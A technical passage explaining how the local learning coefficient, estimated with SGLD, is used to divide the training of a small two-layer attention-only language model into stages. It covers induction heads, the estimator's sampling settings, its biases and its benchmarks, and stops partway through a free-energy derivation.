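# Tracking the training stages of small attention-only language models with the local learning coefficient

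## The small language model and the prediction strategies it learns

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the training loss constrains a neural network's weights. Since 2024, researchers at Timaeus, the University of Melbourne and elsewhere have tracked it through the training of small language models to divide that training into stages. Training adjusts a language model's millions of weights over many thousands of small steps, so that the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, gradually falls. Some abilities, however, appear within a short stretch of training with hardly any visible change in the loss.

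To find such changes, researchers usually have to guess in advance which ability to test for. Computing the LLC requires only the weights, the loss and some data, so it avoids that guess. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the LLC to find five stages in the training of a two-layer language model. Theorists have also simplified attention models until they could derive the course of training mathematically, and some of these derivations produce stages too. Whether a measurement can detect stages without anyone knowing what to look for, and whether those stages are the ones that theory derives, are open questions. The answers depend on what this small model can learn.

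### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually follows had probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss for that prediction is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 4.61 nats for a probability of one hundredth. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens would have a loss of 8.52 nats on every prediction.

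The training loss is the average of this quantity over all positions in all texts. For $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each, and weights $w$,

$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\ln p_w\!\left(t^i_k\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_{k-1}\right),$$

where $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of text $i$. At each training step the optimiser takes a batch of texts, computes how the loss on them would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights accordingly. From time to time the training program saves a copy of all the weights, a checkpoint. Everything that researchers later measure "over training" they measure on these saved copies.

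### Attention heads and the residual stream

The models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the first term in a running sum at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer gets its input by applying a linear map to the stream, then adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

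Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax over the resulting scores gives the attention weights. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and that the value and output matrices separately determine what the head copies and how it affects the prediction. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up.

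An attention-only transformer omits the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that a standard transformer uses to process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues omitted them because the network then becomes a sum of terms that one can interpret individually, and because they had made little progress in understanding the feed-forward blocks. They also called the omission a major weakness, since these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

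### From word pairs to copying

The simplest useful strategy is to predict from the current token alone. For example, "Barack" is often followed by "Obama", whatever came before. This strategy relies on corpus bigram statistics, which measure how often one token follows another in the whole training text. A transformer with no attention layers can use only this strategy, because its logits are the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices applied to the current token. It predicts best when that product approximates the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the full table of bigram probabilities has 25 million entries. A residual stream of width 256 limits the product to rank 256, so the weights hold a compressed version of the table.

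Predicting common n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens, takes more context. Many tokens can follow "th", but "on" is very likely when "th" comes after "P" and "y". Hoogland and colleagues give "P/y/th/on" as an example, along with "L/in/ux" and "h/on/or/able". To use such a pattern, the model has to identify the tokens immediately before the current one, which requires attention and some information about position.

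The tokens in a skip n-gram need not be adjacent. For example, if "keep" occurred a little earlier and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to a bigram table plus a set of these three-token patterns, called skip-trigrams. They also found that an attention head cannot treat all three tokens jointly, because one matrix determines which earlier token it attends to and another determines how that token affects the prediction. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Contiguous and gapped patterns overlap a good deal in practice, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) call both "multigrams" in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning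 Coefficient*.

The model stores all of these patterns in its weights. The remaining strategy, in-context copying, instead uses the current input, because a token or phrase that has occurred once in a text may well occur again. One-layer models already do this crudely. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at the fragment "R", attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". Such a head still depends on learned statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow which, and it has no access to how the text used the earlier token, a limit that a second layer removes.

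### The induction circuit

The mechanism consists of two heads in different layers. Take the following input, in which the tokenizer has split the name "Dursley" into three pieces (the numbers mark positions, and spaces are ignored):

Mr (1), D (2), urs (3), ley (4), met (5), Mrs (6), D (7)

The model now has to predict the token at position 8.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 3 it reads "D" from position 2 and writes that information into the stream. Position 3 now carries two facts: its own token is "urs", and the token before it was "D".
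2. In the second layer, an induction head forms a query from the current token, the "D" at position 7. Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head has written, so the query matches positions whose *preceding* token was "D". Position 3 is such a position.
3. The induction head attends to position 3, copies the token there and raises the logit of "urs".

If "urs" does follow, the same procedure at position 8 leads to position 4, and the model predicts "ley".

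Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. In effect, it shifts the keys by one token. A single layer cannot produce this shift, because when a first-layer head computes its keys, position 3 holds no information about the token before it. The best match for "D" is then the earlier "D", and copying from there would predict another "D".

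The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made this test the definition of an induction head. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

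Olsson and colleagues connected induction heads to in-context learning (ICL), meaning that a model predicts late tokens in an input better than early ones without any change to its weights. Other researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their ICL score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means a larger benefit from context. Because the score is relative, a model can improve it by getting worse at early tokens, without predicting late ones any better. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads of small models at test time, most of the in-context learning disappeared. They regard this as strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models with feed-forward blocks is mostly correlational.

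### Corpus bigrams and in-context bigrams

The word "bigram" has two meanings in this literature. Suppose that the token *a* occurs 1,000 times in the training text, and that *b* follows it 800 times and *c* 200 times. Suppose also that the model is reading this input:

a c b a c a b a c a

The token *a* occurs four times before the final *a*, followed by *c* three times and by *b* once. The corpus bigram and the in-context bigram therefore predict different next tokens.

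| Statistic | Probability of *b* | Probability of *c* | Loss if *b* follows | Loss if *c* follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus bigram | 800/1,000 = 0.80 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 | 0.22 nats | 1.61 nats |
| In-context bigram | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.39 nats | 0.29 nats |

The corpus bigram is the same for every input, and a model without attention can store it. The in-context bigram changes from one input to the next, so the model has to compute it from the input, which an induction head can do. In the example, the head's query matches the four positions that come directly after an *a*. If the head spreads its attention evenly over them, three quarters of what it copies is *c* and one quarter is *b*, the same proportions in which they follow *a* in the input.

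Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this second kind of bigram. They trained small attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each token depends only on the one before, with a different chain for each sequence. The models reached the optimal solution through long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, and they did the same when the task required in-context 3-grams. Hoogland and colleagues describe this progression as similar to the one in their own language model. The comparison needs care because their model first learns corpus bigrams, whose frequencies are estimated by counting token pairs over the training data. A theory in which "bigrams come first" may be about either kind, but only in-context bigrams require an induction head.

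### The model that most of this work shares

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer. The residual stream has width 256, each head has 32 dimensions, and the model takes up to 1,024 tokens at once. It has 3,355,016 parameters, most of them outside the attention heads.

| Component | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1,280,000 | 38.2% |
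| Positional embedding | 262,144 | 7.8% |
| Attention heads, first layer | 263,168 | 7.8% |
| Attention heads, second layer | 263,168 | 7.8% |
| Layer normalisation | 1,536 | under 0.1% |
| Unembedding | 1,285,000 | 38.3% |

More than three quarters of the parameters are in the two matrices that can store corpus bigrams by themselves. The model has to implement n-grams, skip n-grams and induction with sixteen attention heads of about 33,000 parameters each, helped by the positional embedding. That embedding follows a scheme called Shortformer, which adds positions to the queries and keys but not to the residual stream, so position can influence where a head attends but is not part of what it copies.

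Hoogland and colleagues cut the GPT-2 tokenizer's vocabulary from roughly 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep the model small. The smaller vocabulary splits many everyday words into several tokens, so some of the first bigrams the model learns are word completions such as "ab/out" and "mot/ion". Each pair is also far more frequent than it would be with the full vocabulary. The researchers suspect this helps explain why the end of the first, bigram-learning stage stands out so clearly in their measurements.

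The training text was a filtered subset of the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of varied writing. Training ran for 50,000 steps with 100 sequences per step, about 5 billion tokens, in a single pass through the data. The optimiser was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.05 and a constant learning rate of 0.001. The constant rate helps in studying stages, because many training runs change the rate on a schedule, which can produce bends in a curve that are unrelated to what the model is learning. The program saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in total, although most of the analysis used every tenth one. A run took about six hours on one A100 graphics processor.

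Several later studies build on this work. Wang and colleagues analysed the same training run head by head. They number layers and heads from 0, so "1:6" means the seventh head of the second layer. They identify 0:1 and 0:4 as the previous-token heads and 1:6 and 1:7 as the induction heads. *Structural Inference* (2025) and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) use the same architecture. The common model makes results easy to compare, but two papers that agree about head 1:6 may be describing the same network.

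### How the study changed between versions

The first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in February 2024. It used two probes to look for training stages in both the language model and a much smaller transformer that performs linear regression. The probes were the local learning coefficient (LLC) and essential dynamics, which applies principal component analysis to the model's outputs across checkpoints. Essential dynamics needs careful interpretation because even a random walk can produce similar curves. A workshop paper from the same year, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), already used only the LLC.

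The 2025 versions of the main study also centre on the LLC, and Hoogland and colleagues moved the material on essential dynamics into a separate paper. They changed the title twice, first to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, where degeneracy means that the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. In the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, "and" replaced "Drives". The weaker word fits the evidence better, because the researchers show that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in what the model computes but leave the question of whether one causes the other to future work.

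## How the local learning coefficient is defined and estimated

The LLC measures degeneracy, the freedom of the weights to change while the loss stays low, using the volume of low-loss weights around a given point. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a coefficient that Sumio Watanabe had introduced for whole models. Watanabe founded singular learning theory, the statistical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. The LLC has an exact definition but can't be computed exactly for a language model, so every curve of the LLC over training shows estimates. These depend on several settings of the sampling procedure, some of which change what the estimate measures.

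### Measuring freedom by volume

Take a setting of weights $w^*$ at which the loss has a local minimum, and a small ball $B$ around it that contains no point of lower loss. For a threshold $\epsilon$, measure the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon)=\mathrm{vol}\{w\in B:\ \ell(w)\le \ell(w^*)+\epsilon\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, whereas $\ell_n$ is the average over $n$ actual examples. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe discovered:

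$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume follows a plain power law, so halving the threshold multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) therefore describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as close to the truth. A lower LLC means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

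Simple examples show where the exponent comes from. If the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight, it is at most $\epsilon$ when $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/2}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With $d$ such weights, the low-loss region is a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss can range over the full width of $B$ at any threshold, so it contributes 0. If the loss grows as $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the weight contributes 1/4.

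These contributions add up when each weight has its own term in the loss, but weights in a network usually act together. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example $(u+v)^2$, in which a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$. The low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2 although there are two weights. The following table lists some losses in two weights, with the minimum at the origin.

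| Loss | LLC | Volume left when the threshold halves | Second derivatives at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 50% | 2, 2 |
| $100w_1^2+100w_2^2$ | 1 | 50% | 200, 200 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4$ | 3/4 | 59% | 2, 0 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 71% | 2, 0 |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 71% | 0, 0 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 | 84% | 0, 0 |

The last column gives the curvature, which researchers often use to measure how flat a minimum is. Multiplying a quadratic loss by 100 makes the low-loss region ten times narrower in each direction, which changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Conversely, two losses can have the same second derivatives at the minimum but different LLCs, as $w_1^2$ and $w_1^2+w_2^4$ do. Rescaling a weight also changes the curvature, but Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays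 the same under any smooth and invertible change of variables near the minimum.

Calculating the coefficient exactly for a real network requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry. This has to be worked out separately for each model, and mathematicians have done so for only a few families. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and proposes them as a reference for judging numerical estimates. The bounds match known exact values when the network has a single input, but they can be too high when it has more. No comparable bound exists for an attention-only transformer, apart from the general limit of $d/2$.

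### From a volume to an average loss

The estimator uses the average loss of weights drawn at random near the checkpoint, from a distribution that favours low loss. This avoids measuring volumes in millions of dimensions. Suppose the probability density is proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w))$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A larger $n\beta$ then concentrates the draws at lower losses.

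If the volume law is $V(\epsilon)=c\epsilon^{\lambda}$, the volume of weights with excess loss close to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The density multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$, so the excess loss of a random draw follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying this mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

A single weight with loss $aw^2$ confirms this. The draws are normal with variance $1/(2n\beta a)$, so the mean of $aw^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for every value of $a$. A larger $a$ makes the loss increase faster as the weight moves away from zero, but it also keeps the draws closer to zero, and the two effects cancel exactly.

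Lau and colleagues reached the same formula through Watanabe's free energy expansion, in which the LLC is the coefficient of $\ln n$. They also had to keep the draws near the checkpoint. A hard boundary would make sampling difficult, so they added a quadratic penalty on distance:

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over this distribution, the estimate is

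$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

In words, the estimate is $n\beta$ times the mean rise in loss when one disturbs the weights in this particular way.

### Drawing the weights with SGLD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws by adding random noise to something close to ordinary training. Each chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

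$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w^*-w_t)\Big)+\xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell_m$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ texts, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ for each weight. Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for the two-layer language model:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 |
| Steps per chain | 200 |
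| Step size $\eta$ | 0.001 |
| Localisation strength $\gamma$ | 100 |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 21.7 |
| Batch size $m$ | 100 sequences |

With these values, one update does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on 100 sequences and moves the weights downhill by 0.011 times that gradient.
2. It moves each weight back towards its checkpoint value by 5% of its current displacement.
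3. It adds an independent random number to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

The program records the batch loss at every step. It averages the 4,000 losses from the 20 chains, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint and multiplies the difference by 21.7. In a direction that has no effect on the loss, only the noise and the pull back to the checkpoint move the weights. These balance after a few dozen steps, when a weight is typically 0.1 away from its checkpoint value.

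The program reuses the batch losses already computed for the gradient instead of evaluating each draw on the full dataset. It also resets the random seed at each checkpoint, so that all checkpoints receive the same batches in the same order and the same noise. This makes the curve over training smoother, but a smooth curve is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because an error caused by an unrepresentative batch or noise sequence can recur at every checkpoint. Even with the reused losses, the estimates for the two-layer model took around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about six hours for the training run itself. For additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about two hours on a TPU, Google's type of AI processor.

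Lau and colleagues originally set $\beta=1/\ln n$, as Watanabe's theory recommends. For a million sequences, this would make $n\beta$ about 72,000. Multiplying the gradient by such a large number requires a smaller step size to keep the chain stable, and the gradient term eventually overwhelms the noise. The sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues instead replaced the dataset size with the batch size, which gives $n\beta=100/\ln 100=21.7$. The drawback is that the draws reach much higher losses, whereas the LLC concerns the limit in which the excess loss goes to zero.

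### How the sampler fails

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways an estimate can go wrong. If the gradient term is too large, the chain overshoots and the loss explodes. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, each update multiplies the displacement by $1-\frac{\eta}{2}(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$, and the chain stays stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. With the language-model settings, the curvature must be below about 180. If the step size is too small, the chain is still drifting away from the checkpoint when it ends, so the estimate depends on the chain's length. If the localisation is too weak, the chain moves to a region of lower loss and the estimate becomes negative, which the true coefficient cannot be because it is the exponent of a shrinking volume.

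A plot of the running estimate against the number of steps shows all three failures, so Hoogland and colleagues recommend checking such plots while choosing the settings. Their rule of thumb is to make the step size large enough for the estimate to settle within the chain, the localisation as weak as possible without letting chains escape, and $\beta$ as large as possible up to $1/\ln n$. They search over a grid of values at the final checkpoint and then test the chosen settings on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can cause divergence near the beginning.

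The right values differ between models. The one-layer language model in the same study needed a step size of 0.003 and a localisation strength of 300, so its LLC curve is not on the same scale as the two-layer model's. In tests on the regression transformer, batch size had a negligible effect on the estimates, as did dataset size above a threshold.

### The size of the estimates

Over the first stage of the language model's training, the estimated LLC rises by 26.4. Dividing this increase by 21.7 shows that the same kind of random disturbance raises the model's loss by about 1.2 nats more at the end of the stage than at the beginning.

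The absolute values are harder to interpret. Across five training runs, the estimates lie roughly between 75 and 150. If the loss were quadratic in all 3,355,016 parameters, the LLC would be 1,677,508, more than 10,000 times as large. Real degeneracy certainly explains part of the gap. For example, multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible 32-by-32 matrix can be offset exactly in the output matrix, which gives each head 1,024 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss. But sixteen heads provide about 16,000 such directions, far too few to explain the whole gap.

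The sampling settings explain much of the rest. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$, Ji and colleagues give the value of the estimator as a formula, which in the present notation reads

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if its curvature is nonzero but well below that threshold. For the two-layer model, the threshold is 100/21.7, or about 4.6. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the steep directions.

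In this quadratic approximation, very different landscapes can therefore give the same estimate. An estimate of 100 could come from 200 very steep directions and more than three million flat ones, or from a curvature of about 0.0003 in every direction. In the second case the estimate is proportional to the total curvature, which is the kind of quantity the LLC was supposed to improve on.

The draws also fall well outside the immediate neighbourhood of a minimum, which is what the definition describes. An estimate of 100 corresponds to a mean excess loss of 4.6 nats, slightly more than the 4.5 nats by which the test loss falls over all five stages, so on average the disturbed weights have lost about as much predictive ability as training added. Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, where standard settings moved each weight by several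 times its own magnitude.

For these reasons, researchers interpret changes in the estimate rather than its absolute value. There is some evidence that these changes are informative. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, all of which tend to favour simpler solutions. Each change lowered the estimated LLC and raised the test accuracy, while most of the training losses fell to about zero and so did not distinguish the runs. However, such comparisons require the same settings throughout and an error that stays roughly constant from one checkpoint to the next.

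### Comparison with curvature

If curvature affects the estimate, the LLC curve might show nothing beyond what a curvature measure that takes less compute would show. Hoogland and colleagues checked this in their second model, the transformer that performs linear regression. They computed two statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These were its trace, which is the sum of all the curvatures, and its largest eigenvalues, which are the largest curvatures.

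The curvature and the LLC both rose at first. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The LLC curve showed four stage boundaries in this model, and the Hessian statistics showed only one of them.

This is good evidence that the estimate was more than a rescaled trace, at least in that model. It is a limited comparison of the two methods, though, because the LLC was used to define the boundaries that the Hessian missed. Two of the four boundaries were also plainly visible in the loss curve, which therefore did better than the Hessian. Hoogland and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the language model, which used different localisation and temperature settings. One could use the formula of Ji and colleagues for a sharper test, by computing the soft count from the curvatures,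 with the same $\gamma$ and $n\beta$, and subtracting it from the estimate to see what remains.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The most serious objection to an LLC curve is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a model mid-training is not at one. On a slope, about half of a small ball around the checkpoint has a lower loss than the checkpoint. The volume of the ball with loss below a threshold therefore does not shrink to zero as the threshold falls toward the checkpoint's loss, so there is no exponent to measure. At step 900, where the first stage ends, the language model's loss still has about 2.1 nats to fall.

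The slope also biases the estimator downwards. If the loss near the checkpoint is linear, with a gradient of length $g$, the draws drift downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint stops them. Their mean excess loss is then $-n\beta g^2/\gamma$, so the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2g^2/\gamma$, or $-4.7g^2$ with the language-model settings. Stronger localisation reduces this bias and makes the estimator usable in mid-training. However, it also raises the curvature threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so fewer directions count towards the estimate, which moves further from the quantity in the definition.

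Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond mainly with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues had tested the estimator on networks trained by gradient descent, which need not have reached an exact minimum, and recovered the coefficient of the nearby minimum. Earlier work on small autoencoders had produced sensible values throughout training. In the language model, the estimates were stable at all checkpoints once the localisation was strong enough. Stability is necessary for interpreting the curve, but a biased estimator can also be stable. Hoogland and colleagues call a theoretical explanation an open problem, but speculate that the procedure might measure the LLC of a different loss function that has a critical point at the current weights.

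The losses also depart in a smaller way from singular learning theory, which assumes independent observations. A language model's loss sums over predictions from overlapping stretches of the same text. On the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared their loss with one that meets the assumption. The two losses ranked the checkpoints in the same order and gave nearly identical estimates except at the last checkpoint.

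Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, try to identify the other loss function. They arrange the probabilities of continuations given contexts in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes. In text from the Pile, one strong mode with two-token contexts consists of phrases such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected", followed by "to". Another links the inside of a bracket to the closing bracket.

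The strength of a mode, measured by its singular value, depends on how common its pattern is. In the simplest case, one context is always followed by one particular token, and that token occurs nowhere else. The singular value is then the square root of the context's probability, so a context with probability 1/100 gives a mode of strength 0.1, and one with probability 1/1,000,000 gives a mode of strength 0.001. Dropping all modes below a cutoff gives a simplified version of the data that keeps only the common patterns.

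Chen and Murfet then ask whether the LLC estimate would differ if one computed it on the simplified data. Suppose that, wherever the chains go, the two datasets give gradients that differ by less than $A$ and losses that differ by less than $B$. Let $Q$ bound the slope of the loss and $M$ bound its curvature. With a constant step size, and leaving out error terms that vanish for large samples, the two estimates differ with high probability by less than

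$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are small enough, the estimator cannot distinguish the real data from the simplified data. A model that has learned the common patterns but not yet the rare ones is far from a minimum of its real loss, though it could be close to a minimum of the simplified loss. That would explain why the estimates behave so well in mid-training. Chen and Murfet say they have not completely resolved the question, since they do not prove that a checkpoint is such a minimum.

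The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes the insensitivity to rare patterns, supported only by a plausibility argument, and it requires large batches, whereas SGLD is useful because its batches are small. The curvature must also stay below $\gamma/(n\beta)$. This limit is 30 for the settings that Chen and Murfet used on the larger model Pythia-6.9B. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a curvature of 150 for a small image network. For the two-layer language model, the limit would be 4.6. If the curvature stayed below that, the pull towards the checkpoint would outweigh the loss in every direction, so no direction would contribute more than 1/4 to the estimate.

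Even if the bound is loose, Chen and Murfet's analysis suggests that the inverse temperature controls the resolution of the estimate. A larger $\beta$ multiplies the differences between the real and the simplified data, so rarer patterns begin to affect the estimate. The language model's LLC curve uses a single value, $n\beta=21.7$, and a different value might reveal changes that involve rarer patterns. Chen and Murfet note that researchers had so far varied the temperature mainly to find settings that work.

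### Tests against known values

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reported an early check of SGLD, comparing it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard sampler that uses the whole dataset. The comparison was useful because SGLD's use of small batches removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased. On a small network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the two samplers agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They could still share an error, and this check did not include the surest test, which is to run a sampler where the true coefficient is known.

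Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession. Such a network computes only what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Mathematicians have derived the exact LLC for such networks. Lau and colleagues had already tested their estimator on these networks, but could compare its results only with the lowest LLC among all the minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed individual minima with known LLCs. These were either the most degenerate minima in the network, in models of up to about 100 million parameters, or more typical minima, in models of up to about 10,000.

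On the most degenerate minima, plain SGLD's average error came close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often the estimates ranked two minima correctly, which matters more than the absolute error when tracking the LLC over training. The adaptive samplers again did better. In smaller networks, where they could compare typical minima directly with the most degenerate ones, plain SGLD was accurate at the typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate. Because this error depends on the degree of degeneracy, it does not cancel when one compares two checkpoints that differ in degeneracy. If a model becomes more degenerate during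 training, SGLD may exaggerate the fall in the LLC.

Little theory supports using SGLD to estimate the local learning coefficient. Most proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so this assumption fails for every such network with more than one layer. They report that local sampling succeeds in their experiments, but that this success has no theoretical explanation. They also warn that other models can have kinds of degeneracy that deep linear networks lack.

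The benchmark conditions differed greatly from those of the language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland followed the original recipe with a million examples, so $n\beta$ was about 72,000. They used a localisation strength of 1, which made the curvature threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ about 0.00001, compared with 4.6 for the language model. Their chains ran for 50,000 steps, of which they used only the last tenth. Every test point was an exact minimum. The benchmark shows that the method can recover true coefficients under favourable conditions, but it does not establish how close the language-model estimates come to any true coefficient.

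Hitchcock and Hoogland compared RMSProp-SGLD with plain SGLD on one similar model, a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads over training, for which the true values are unknown. Only RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. It broke down and returned no number when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value without any obvious warning. Hoogland and colleagues had used plain SGLD for the two-layer model, so the best available check on that model's LLC curve is whether the same features reappear with other random seeds and other measurements.

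## How plateaus in the coefficient divide training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve is flat or nearly flat. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where Watanabe's theory describes learning as a series of jumps between regions of weights with different LLCs. The LLC stays constant between jumps. If gradient training works similarly, a flat stretch suggests that the model has reached one solution and has not yet moved to the next.

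### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning does not settle on a single set of weights. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution $\varphi$ over all possible weights, and multiplies the density at each $w$ by $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ after $n$ examples, so that weights that fit the data well gain probability. Rescaled to a total of one, the result is the posterior. The probability of a region $U$ of weights depends on its free energy,

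$$F_n(U)=-\ln\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

A lower free energy means a higher probability. If one region's free energy is lower by $x$, that region is $e^x$ times as probable.

The volume law from the definition of the LLC gives an approximate value. Let $w^*$ be the best point in the region. Weights whose loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by less than about $1/n$ explain the $n$ examples almost as well as $w^*$ does, and they supply most of the integral. Their volume is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying this volume by $e^{-n\ell_n(w^*)}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

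$$F_n(U)\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n .$$

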